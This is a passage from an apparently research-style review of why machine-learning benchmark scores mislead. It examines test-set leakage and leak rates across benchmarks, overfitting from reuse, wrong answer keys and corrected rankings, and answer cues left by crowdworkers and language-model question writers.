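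An unnoticed difference in difficulty could therefore produce a gap as large as the 8 points on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues matched difficulty partly by counting the calculations in GSM8K's stored solutions, a method they describe as a rough estimate. The variation between models is better evidence of leakage than the size of the gap. Among models that scored above 70% on GSM8K, some did slightly better on GSM1k and others much worse. If GSM1k were simply harder, it should have lowered every model's score, as the new images did.

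In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) proposes a strict standard for matched sets. Without contamination, a reader should be unable to tell which set an item came from. Only a random split made before training meets this standard exactly, and Braun classes GSM1k as an approximate match. Comparing items from before and after a model's training cutoff is worse, because topics and vocabulary change. Braun cites work by Das and colleagues in which a program could tell the older and newer texts apart without using the model.

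### Overfitting by repeated use

Recht and colleagues set out to test whether reusing a test set inflates scores even when none of it has leaked into training. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and reports whichever scores best on a 1,000-item test. Each score has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the best of 100 independent scores is on average 2.5 standard errors too high, so the developer reports about 83%. On a fresh test the model would drop back to 80%. Reuse affects which version the developer picks and, unlike leakage, doesn't change what a model has learned. The inflation is larger on small benchmarks, and the same procedure on a 100-item test would give about 90%.

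If reusing the test set had caused the drop on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, later models should have lost more on the new images, because they had more opportunity to benefit from reuse. They lost less, so reuse is probably not the main cause. The results don't rule out that reuse lowered every model's new score by the same amount.

Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, offers a cleaner test because it usually splits each test set at random, so the two parts can't differ systematically in difficulty. Entrants see their score on the public part after every submission, and the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little or no overfitting, and even among the top entries the effect was typically below one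 point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or splits that weren't random. One had 400 public items and 100 private ones, and another split brain recordings by person.

One reason may be that models make similar predictions. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) showed that ImageNet models agree far more than their accuracy alone would imply, and proved that such agreement limits overfitting, since a developer who tests a hundred similar models gets far fewer than a hundred independent chances to score well by luck.

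These results suggest that picking the best scorer on a test of several thousand items does little harm. They are less reassuring about language models, whose developers can also train on text that contains or resembles the test.

### Leak rates by source and date

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for 46 terabytes of text and searched it for items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted the item as leaked if at least 80% of the strings appeared somewhere in the text. For reading tests, they searched for the passage instead of the question.

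The table shows the share of each benchmark's items that leaked into DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text up to 2022, and into two unfiltered web crawls from early 2025. It leaves out four benchmarks that rework or translate others.

| Benchmark | Source of items | Published | Text to 2022 | January 2025 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing text** | | | | | |
| SQuAD | Wikipedia passages | 2016 | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |
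| ARC-Easy | School science exams | 2018 | 32.3% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science exams | 2018 | 32.6% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| CoQA | Stories and articles | 2018 | 18.4% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| HellaSwag | WikiHow, video captions | 2019 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MMLU | Exams and practice questions | 2020 | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| MATH-500 | Maths competitions | 2021 | 3.2% | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| AGIEval | Entrance and licensing exams | 2023 | 3.1% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
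| SWE-bench | GitHub | 2023 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| AIME-2024 | Maths competition | 2024 | 0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding contests | 2024 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Newly written** | | | | | |
| OpenBookQA | Crowdworkers | 2018 | 15.6% | 14.6% | 30.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | Crowdworkers | 2018 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Social IQa | Crowdworkers | 2019 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| WinoGrande | Crowdworkers | 2019 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
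| GSM8K | Paid problem writers | 2021 | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| MBPP | Crowdworkers | 2021 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval | Researchers | 2021 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| GPQA | Experts | 2023 | 0% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Experts | 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Items copied from the web leak more than new items. Among benchmarks released by 2021, seven used existing text and seven used new items. Their median leak rates in the text up to 2022 were 27.7% for existing text and 0.4% for new items. Matches for SQuAD and CoQA don't reveal the answers, because models receive the passage anyway, but the median for existing text is still 27.7% without those two benchmarks. Much of the copied material was online before it was used in a benchmark. For example, 3.1% of AGIEval's items appear in text that predates the benchmark.

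Across all 20 benchmarks, median leakage in the 2025 crawls was 2.7% and 4.0% for those built from existing text, and 0.2% and 0.8% for those with newly written items. New items leak after publication when other people copy them. Xu and colleagues found GSM8K problems in later benchmarks and online quizzes, and GPQA and OpenBookQA questions in papers and blog posts that quoted them as examples. Although its questions were newly written, OpenBookQA has leaked more than most of the benchmarks copied from existing text.

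The rates can jump within a month, as SQuAD's did from 2.7% to 33.0%. A single site may be enough to cause such a jump. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French-English models, identifies an educational website that reproduced much of MMLU's electrical engineering section, with answers and explanations. In small benchmarks, one or two problems also change the rate a lot, since AIME-2024's 10% is three problems out of 30.

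Benchmarks with a zero in the table may still have leaked. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that HellaSwag's creators scraped part of its text from WikiHow, yet Xu and colleagues found none of it. *Gaperon* used a looser search, for only the end of the prompt and the correct continuation, and found 19% of the WikiHow items in the training data of OLMo-2, an open model. The table also shows almost no leakage for SWE-bench, although models have reproduced its fixes from memory.

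Results from other searches are similar for MMLU but less consistent for OpenBookQA. *FLUX* (2026) reports 243 training documents that overlapped with nine benchmarks. Of these, 117 matched MMLU, but only one matched Social IQa and one matched OpenBookQA.

How developers filter training text can matter as much as where a benchmark's items came from. *Gaperon* estimates that OLMo-1's training data contained 1% of MMLU's questions and OLMo-2's contained 24%. To find out why, its researchers hid 35 benchmark items among almost 100,000 web documents and ran several filters that rate text quality. The filter used for OLMo-2 ranked every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only that top 5%, a leaked item becomes about 20 times as common in the remaining text. The filter seems to favour short questions followed by answers and explanations, so an exam-like layout may be a warning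 sign that readers can see when a benchmark is released.

### Leak rates and inflated scores

A high leak rate doesn't reliably mean greatly inflated scores, as MMLU and GSM8K illustrate. Xu and colleagues found 0.2% of GSM8K in the text up to 2022, enough to add at most 0.2 points to a model's score. The 5.5% they found in January 2025 could add only 1.7 points for a model that would otherwise score 70%. Both effects are far too small to explain an 8-point gap between GSM8K and GSM1k. If memory caused that gap, the problems probably reached the models by another route, such as the maths collections that developers add late in training.

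MMLU has the opposite pattern. OLMo-2-7B scored 6.2 points higher on the 24% of questions found in its training data than on the rest. If leakage caused that whole difference, it raised the total score by 1.5 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because all ten models in *Gaperon*'s comparison did better on those questions, which may be easier. Their gaps ranged from 3.8 to 8.5 points, and OLMo-2's was in the middle of that range even though the search covered its own training text.

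HellaSwag allows a rough correction for this. OLMo-2-1B scored 4.3 points higher on the WikiHow items found in its training data than on WikiHow items overall, while seven other models scored an average of 1.6 points higher on those same items. The extra 2.7 points may be due to leakage, but the leaked items make up only about 13% of HellaSwag, so the effect on the overall score would be under half a point.

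Studies that remove leaked items usually report small changes too. *PEGASUS* (2019), a paper on a summarisation model, reports that 15–20% of one news test overlapped with the training text, but that removing those items changed scores by no more than 1%. *IronLLM* (2026) reports small differences on most benchmarks for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and *HRM-Text* (2026) reports no significant contamination effect for another model of that size. But *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) reports that accuracy was 3% to 10% higher on overlapping items, though that comparison doesn't adjust for difficulty.

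*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) removed the leaked items from three sets of spoken questions. For a better baseline, it also removed the same number of random items 100 times to see how much scores would change by chance. It found a significant drop for one training mix on one test but no major effect overall.

These results may not carry over to the largest models. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose with the number of copies, and larger models benefited more from the same number. A leak rate counts how many items appear at least once, so it doesn't distinguish one copy from a thousand.

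### Reworded items and similar text

Exact searches also miss reworded items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training examples that would teach a model to solve a test item, however the examples were worded. They searched 1% of the pretraining text of Olmo 3, a later open model, and all the data used to train it after pretraining. A program picked out the examples most similar to the test items, and language models judged whether they were equivalent.

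Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of problems from the contest site CodeForces. Developers' standard filters removed at most 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. MBPP's items were new when its creators published them, and Xu and colleagues found almost none of them word for word. But one MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, and many programmers have written code that does this. This kind of leakage seems to depend more on how common the task is than on who wrote the item.

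The definition of a duplicate is broad. It includes more general problems that need the same algorithm, and many people would call learning from those ordinary education. The percentages also depend heavily on the second judge, which rechecked the pairs the first judge flagged. The first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, and at that rate it would almost always flag at least one false duplicate among 100 candidates.

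Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves:

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies, trained half | Exact copies, other half | Reworded, trained half | Reworded, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (story puzzles) | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
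| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

For MuSR and ZebraLogic, the reworded columns show whichever version did best on the trained half. ZebraLogic is a poor test case because Olmo 3's original training data already contained about half of its items. The model's developers have since fixed this error.

The MuSR result shows that matched test sets can miss the effect of leakage. Training on exact copies of half the test raised scores on the other half by 21 points, almost as much as on the copied half. Someone comparing the two halves would see a gap of 0.6 points and conclude that leakage had no effect. A small gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores could likewise hide a large gain from training on similar problems, if that training helped equally on both.

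Whether such a gain is inflation depends on how far the skill carries over to other tasks. Training on MuSR didn't improve Olmo 3's scores on another set of detective stories, but those scores were close to chance, so this is only weak evidence that the skill didn't carry over. Training on reworded MBPP tasks raised the score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like a general improvement in Python.

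In a more realistic experiment, the team put 500 reworded MuSR items among 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than clean versions trained without those items. For Olmo 3, more than half of that difference arose because the clean version got worse during training. The team also based the number of duplicates per item on MBPP, since it found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

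Training text can even raise a score by using the same words as the benchmark. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured this similarity in wording with cross-entropy, −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w), where Q(w) is a word's share of the benchmark and P(w) its share of the training text. A lower number means a closer match. For a benchmark consisting only of "heat" and "cold" in equal parts, the result would be 3 bits if each word made up an eighth of the training text and 4 bits if each made up a sixteenth.

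The researchers trained models from scratch on different collections of web text. On all ten benchmarks compared, models were more accurate when the words in their training text matched the benchmark's more closely. Those collections differ in many other ways, so the team also selected the 20% of documents in DCLM that best matched the words of seven benchmarks. A model trained on them scored 4.1 points higher on those benchmarks than one trained on a random selection. When the team first removed documents that shared a 13-word run with a benchmark item, the gain was still 3.4 points.

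Most of that gain therefore came without verbatim copies, so a search for leaked items would have missed its cause. The experiment probably overstates what happens by accident, because the researchers chose documents to match the benchmarks. The models were also fairly small and had not yet had any instruction training. The word measure did not predict results on arithmetic, grammar and non-English tests.

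### Fresh items as a remedy

If old items leak, designers can keep adding new ones and test each model only on items published after its training data end. LiveCodeBench does this with dated contest problems, and Xu and colleagues found none of the 880 they checked in either 2025 crawl. That is encouraging but weak evidence that this works, because they also found at most one item from HumanEval, which never changes. The protection can be brief, since a tenth of the AIME-2024 problems, which were new in early 2024, were in a web crawl a year later.

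Designers can also keep items private, as Zhang and colleagues initially did with GSM1k, which can prevent leaks even if it doesn't delay saturation.

Neither remedy prevents developers from training on similar problems. If training on half of MuSR can raise scores on the other half by 21 points, training on last year's questions may also raise scores on this year's. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. A gain on only one would suggest the model had learned that benchmark's style.

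Fresh items may also be harder or easier than the ones they replace. In the ImageNet replication, a small change in image selection moved scores by 14 points. Comparing this year's model on new items with last year's model on old ones is therefore risky. Designers can avoid this by rerunning older models on each new batch, although those models have a small disadvantage if the new items concern recent events.

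## Experiments that correct wrong answer keys

To measure the harm from a wrong answer key, researchers correct the key and rescore the same models on the same items. They use new matched items to measure how much leaked questions inflate a score. If the mistakes in the key are random, the label-noise formula implies that correcting them should raise the strongest models' scores without changing the order of the models. Critics who cite a high error rate as a reason to distrust a leaderboard assume that the errors help some models more than others.

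### Ten test sets in 2021

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten popular collections of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a method called confident learning to find labels that were likely wrong. For each item, a model that wasn't trained on it gives a probability for each possible label. The method uses these probabilities to estimate how often annotators mistook each class for each other class, and so the total number of errors. It then flags that many items, starting with those where the given label's probability is furthest below that of another label.

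Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where they reviewed only a sample. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five thought the given label applied. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. Error rates averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million doodles.

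These are minimums, because the crowdworkers never saw the unflagged items. For ImageNet, experts reviewed almost 2,000 flagged and unflagged images, spending about a minute on each, and found problems with 16% of the unflagged ones. This raises the estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to about 20%. But more than half of the problems in unflagged images were pictures of two things, where the given label and another label were both right. If such pictures don't count as errors, the rate is about 9%.

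Correcting the labels left the rankings of 34 ImageNet models and 13 CIFAR-10 models essentially unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, the corrections nearly reversed the rankings. Among the 34 ImageNet models, ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first, while the much larger NASNet fell from first to 29th.

Northcutt and colleagues then tested how common such images would have to be to change the overall ranking of the models. Images with a clear corrected label made up 2.9% of the test, and the researchers raised that share by randomly removing correctly labelled images. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when the share reached about 9%.

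The full test was so stable because a small share of mislabelled items can reorder only models that are nearly tied on the rest. Suppose that, by the corrected labels, one model leads by g points on the correctly labelled items and trails by h points on the mislabelled ones. The two models tie when the mislabelled share equals g/(g + h). For a tie at a 9% share, h has to be about ten times g, and at 2.9% it has to be about 33 times g.

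The reversal may also be partly due to how the researchers found the images. They used a ResNet-50 to flag images that might be mislabelled, and an image got a corrected label only if the workers agreed with that model's prediction. The resulting set favours models whose predictions resemble a ResNet-50's.

### MMLU subject by subject

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts rechecked 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Error rates varied enormously:

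| Subject | Faulty questions | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57% | Wrong key |
| Logical fallacies | 26% | Unclear question |
| College chemistry | 25% | Wrong key |
| Professional law | 18% | More than one correct answer |
| Human sexuality | 17% | Unclear question |
| Median subject | 3% | |
| Nine subjects, including college physics | 0% | |

Weighting the subjects by size gives an estimate that 6.49% of questions in the whole benchmark are faulty. Only 1.42% of questions simply have the wrong option marked as correct. Another 2.9% have unclear wording or options, 1.5% have several correct answers and 0.6% have none. Some faults arose when MMLU's creators copied the questions. In chemistry, for example, they sometimes copied part of a multi-line question as the first option and lost the last option as a result.

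Gema and colleagues report large changes in rank in the five worst subjects. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, rose from 16th to first in virology once they dropped the faulty questions. However, it ranked 16th on a leaderboard of more than 50 models and first in a group of ten. Only 43 sound virology questions remained, and the ten models answered between 37 and 40 of them correctly, with four tied for first.

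The comparison also shows GPT-4's score in human sexuality dropping from 91% to 43% after the removal of 17 faulty questions, which can't be right. A model that answered 91% of all the questions correctly must have answered at least 85% of the sound ones correctly, so the drop is more likely due to a scoring error than to the answer key. Overall, the comparison is weak evidence about how models rank on MMLU as a whole, where a much smaller share of the questions are faulty.

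In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the key. They may have, but most of the faulty questions in these two subjects have more than one correct answer, so a model could also match the key by choosing one of the correct answers.

### False failures near the ceiling

Rankings aren't the only thing a wrong key can distort. Developers also read through a model's failures to learn what it can't do, and a wrong key puts correct answers among them. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 open-ended items, and 5% of them have wrong keys that no model ever matches:

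| Published score | True accuracy | Items marked wrong | Correct answers among them | False share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.2% | 400 | 32 | 8% |
| 80% | 84.2% | 200 | 42 | 21% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 100 | 47 | 47% |
| 94% | 98.9% | 60 | 49 | 82% |
| 95% | 100% | 50 | 50 | 100% |

More than nine in ten failures by the model at 60% are real mistakes, so a developer can mostly ignore the wrong keys, but the model at 95% has no real mistakes among its failures. Wrong keys also make strong models look closer than they are. A model at 94% appears to fail three quarters as often as one at 92%, but it makes only a third as many mistakes.

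Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, measured the false share on older benchmarks, most of which people considered saturated. They gave samples from 15 of them to leading models of the time and inspected every item that at least one model failed. They corrected wrong keys and removed badly written questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. Here are four of them:

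| Benchmark | Faulty items | Share of failures caused by the test |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 30 of 300 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 27 of 300 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 5 of 200 | 10% |
| MMLU high-school maths | 2 of 270 | 5% |

Even on the 274 sound GSM8K problems, OpenAI's o1 at its highest setting made two mistakes, and Mistral Small, the weakest of the 24 models, made 19. Faulty problems added about five failures to the average model's total. If they added five for each of these two models, they caused about 70% of o1's failures but only about 20% of Mistral Small's.

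SVAMP and GSM8K have almost the same error rate, but the average model lost 14.5 marks to faulty items on SVAMP and 4.9 on GSM8K. If models failed every faulty item, GSM8K's 9% error rate would cap scores at 91%. The average model scored 96.6% on the original items, so models evidently matched the answer key on most of the faulty ones. Some of these are ambiguous, and the models may have read them as the author did. GSM8K has also leaked, so models may have memorized some of its answers. An estimate of the ceiling should therefore count only items on which a good answer is marked wrong, which can be far fewer than the items an auditor flags. But Vendrow and colleagues never inspected items that every model passed, so they would have missed any wrong key that all the models matched.

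False failures accumulate in the same way on image benchmarks. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses a newer and more thorough relabelling of ImageNet, in which annotators marked every noticeable object in all 50,000 images of the usual test set. By this standard, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among the images that one ResNet-50 gets wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in a varied group get wrong.

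These results matter for anyone who builds a hard benchmark by keeping the items that models fail, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did. Guo fitted a curve to the ImageNet results and found that each time such a filter halves the number of surviving images, the share with wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4. A builder could use this curve to forecast the error rate before release. It worked well for filters made from other kinds of models on the same images, missing by an average of 2.4 percentage points. On a new set of images, however, it predicted that 46% of the labels surviving the strictest filter would be wrong, but 67% were.

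### Two benchmarks with very high error rates

Guo also corrected the labels of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that a strong classifier had failed to recognise in any of 324 crops. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct answer in the key. When Guo accepted only objects that annotators had found in the picture, the best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for a quarter of the images previously marked wrong, but lost credit for 13% of those marked right, because its answers had matched the key but named objects that weren't in the picture.

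The order of 103 models hardly changed either. Guo used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between the rankings. Tau is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order. It was 0.93, so only about 3.5% of the pairs had swapped, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. Corrections to Humanity's Last Exam raised scores by around ten points but also left the order of seven models almost intact.

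The main counterexample comes from benchmarks in which a model turns a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A program runs the model's query and the annotator's query, then compares the results. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used an AI reviewer and human experts to check two of these benchmarks. They found errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev items and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow items they could check. One BIRD question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the annotator's query also counts kindergarten.

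Jin and colleagues then took 100 random items from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them and reran 16 AI agents. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. The former leader dropped to seventh and the runner-up to 11th. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.32.

That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 16 agents, and the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about -0.2 to 0.7. Before correction, the 100 items ranked the agents much as the full set of 1,534 did, with a correlation of 0.85, so the choice of items alone is unlikely to explain the change in rankings. A bigger complication is that the researchers changed more than the answer key. They reworded 19 questions, corrected the background notes for 17 and altered the data behind six, so some agents may have changed rank because their task had become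 clearer. They also revised each item up to three times until they and the AI reviewer agreed, which could favour agents that write queries the way the reviewer does.

Still, some of the changes clearly came from correcting the answer key. On 12 items, CHESS went from wrong to right when only the stored query changed, and on 11 of these its own query had already matched the corrected one. In five cases the annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same mistake on two of those five and lost credit for them when the key was corrected. Researchers who build such agents use BIRD's development set to fix their agents' errors, so they may have taught some agents to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

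*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* offers more evidence that models differ in how often they match wrong keys. Land and Bikel (2026) collected 114 models' answers to almost 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, they modelled the chance that a model of ability θ matches the key as

c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the item's difficulty, a is how steeply the curve rises, c is where it starts and d is the level that very strong models approach. On a sound item, d should be near 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0, and flagged it if the second version fitted better, meaning that stronger models matched the key less often. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys. GPT-5.4 made that judgement after comparing several strong models' opinions, so it could share their misconceptions.

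Most models rarely agreed with these wrong keys, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, did so 78% of the time, against 38% for similar models. Reward models rate other models' answers during training. If 5% of a benchmark's keys were wrong, that difference would add two points to the model's score. Land and Bikel think either the model saw benchmark items in training or its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but they can't tell which.

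### Error rates as a predictor

Here are the corrected tests with a before-and-after ranking of more than ten models:

| Test | Faulty items | Models | Order after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | at least 0.5% | 13 | Essentially unchanged |
| ImageNet | at least 5.8% | 34 | Essentially unchanged |
| ImageNet-Hard, ImageNet images | 32% | 103 | Kendall's tau 0.93 |
| BIRD, 100 items | 48% | 16 | Rank correlation 0.32 |

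Four cases are too few to establish a trend, and the last two differ in much more than their error rates. Guo's 103 classifiers range from old and weak to new and strong, so few pairs had scores close enough for the corrections to reverse their order. The BIRD agents, by contrast, were competing on a single leaderboard. A 48% error rate is a reason to doubt a benchmark, but so far nobody has found a rate above which rankings become unreliable.

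The error rate is also hard to learn at release. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of them. Reviewers who find errors with little effort mostly do so by checking items where models' answers differ from the key. This works only once models can solve the items, which may be long after release for a hard benchmark.

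The rate of wrong answer keys, once known and counted only over items where a correct answer is marked wrong, predicts the highest score a model can honestly get and the share of failures that are false for models scoring just below that. It is a poor guide to how weaker models rank, because most of their failures are real. If 5% of keys are wrong in this way, a developer has good reason to recheck every failure of a model that scores 94%, but no reason to think that a model at 55% is really better than one at 60%.

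## Experiments that change the question writers or the answer format

The wording of an item can reveal the answer even if the answer key is correct. Researchers check for this with a partial-input test, in which they hide part of each item, such as the question, and see whether a model still beats chance. If it does, the visible part contains cues to the answer, and a high score is weaker evidence that the model can do the task.

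Most experiments on question writers date from 2018 to 2021 and used small models such as BERT, usually trained on thousands of items from the benchmark being tested. Current language models mostly take a benchmark without that training, so we can't use the old scores to estimate how much they gain from cues that question writers leave. Newer studies still find such cues in items that language models wrote.

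### Habits that give away the answer

In SNLI, a benchmark from 2015, a model must classify a sentence as definitely true, possibly true or definitely false, given another sentence. To make the items, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the crowdworkers' sentences alone, without the captions. It labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later benchmark with more varied sources, the classifier scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

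SNLI's crowdworkers often wrote a false sentence by adding "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone in the caption was sleeping. They often wrote a true one by replacing "dog" with "animal", and one that might be true by adding a purpose or a reason. The instructions probably taught them some of these habits. In the example the workers saw, two running dogs became "animals outdoors" in the true sentence, and the sentence that might be true ended with "to catch a stick".

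Gururangan and colleagues then split SNLI's test items by whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. This gap probably overstates how much the model relied on cues, because in many of the other items the cues point to the wrong label. Deleting the easy items to remove these cues can create new ones. For example, if a designer removes every false sentence containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is not false.

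These cues are still in SNLI. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model given only the second sentence of each pair was most confident when that sentence was false, and its top cues were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

Models can also learn the habits of individual writers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) showed this with three crowdsourced benchmarks. In one of them, OpenBookQA, only 84 people wrote the 5,457 science questions studied, and one person wrote 24% of them. BERT could identify that person's questions quite reliably from the text. Including the writer's identity with each question raised the model's accuracy in answering them from 52.2% to 56.4%.

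The effect was larger when the test questions came only from people whose questions the model hadn't seen in training. Geva and colleagues tested this with five groups of less prolific OpenBookQA writers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but accuracy dropped for all five.

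Geva and colleagues tested whether some people just write harder questions by moving up to 30% of a prolific writer's questions from the test set to the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which wouldn't have happened if the questions were simply hard. It hardly changed for MultiNLI, where 380 people had written about 400,000 items. A benchmark's documentation often gives the number of writers, so readers can spot this risk at release. The risk mainly affects models that train on the same writers' items, but a current model may do this by accident if its training data includes the benchmark's training set.

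### A randomised trial of crowdworker training

Partial-input tests reveal cues but don't show how to prevent them. To find out how, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to four groups, which all wrote reading questions with four answer options. One group just wrote questions, and another also had to explain what made each question hard. The other two took a tutorial and then went through three rounds of feedback, with the weaker writers leaving after each round. One of these groups got feedback from experts, and the other got it mostly from fellow crowdworkers.

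Each group produced about 1,500 questions. Nangia and colleagues tested them on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and UnifiedQA, a model that its developers had trained on 15 other question sets:

| Group | Cost per question | RoBERTa accuracy | UnifiedQA accuracy | RoBERTa's gap to people | UnifiedQA's gap to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | $1.75 | 88.8% | 93.6% | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
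| With explanations | $2.00 | 86.5% | 91.4% | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Crowdworker feedback | $5.00 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Expert feedback | $3.76 | 81.3% | 87.7% | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

The gaps in the last two columns cover only questions on which all the checkers agreed. On those questions, expert feedback about doubled the gap between each model and human performance. On the full set of questions, UnifiedQA's gap was no larger with expert feedback (3.0 points) than with none (3.3), because people also made more mistakes on the harder questions. Asking for explanations had little effect, and about half of a sample of explanations were copies or near-copies of others.

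Expert feedback also removed some cues that let a model answer without seeing the question. When RoBERTa saw only the passage and the options, it scored 69.9% on the untrained group's items and 52.0% on the expert-feedback group's. From the options alone, it scored about 35% for every group, against 25% by chance. Always picking the longest option would have done nearly as well, because correct options tended to be longer than wrong ones in all four groups.

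Benchmarks labeled "written by crowdworkers" therefore differ quite a lot in difficulty. Nangia and colleagues didn't compare crowdworkers with expert writers, though, and they can't separate the effect of teaching writers from the effect of selecting them, because only a fifth of those who finished the tutorial reached the final round. The extra difficulty wouldn't have lasted long anyway, since UnifiedQA scored 87.7% on the hardest set without training on any of it.

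A companion study of existing benchmarks also suggests that authorship isn't decisive. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, measured how well 29 test sets could separate the strongest models of the time. They fitted each item with the kind of curve that Land and Bikel later used to find wrong keys, with d fixed at 1, and took its slope at the ability θ of the best model. With s = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), the slope is

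a(1 − c)s(1 − s),

where b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates models and c is the chance of a lucky guess. An item that all strong models get right has a slope near zero, because a better model has nothing to gain on it.

By this measure, Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO had the most headroom, while SNLI, MultiNLI and CommitmentBank had little. Crowdworkers wrote the questions in Quoref and MC-TACO and the sentences in SNLI and MultiNLI, so authorship alone can't explain the difference. Vania and colleagues also found no obvious link between a test set's creation date and its difficulty.

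### Items written by language models

Language models now do much of the writing that crowdworkers used to do, and their writing has predictable patterns too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested SNLI-style items written by three language models. Classifiers that saw only the second sentence of each item did well on these items, as they do on SNLI. Classifiers trained on one model's items did much better on another model's items than on SNLI, which suggests that different language models produce similar patterns.

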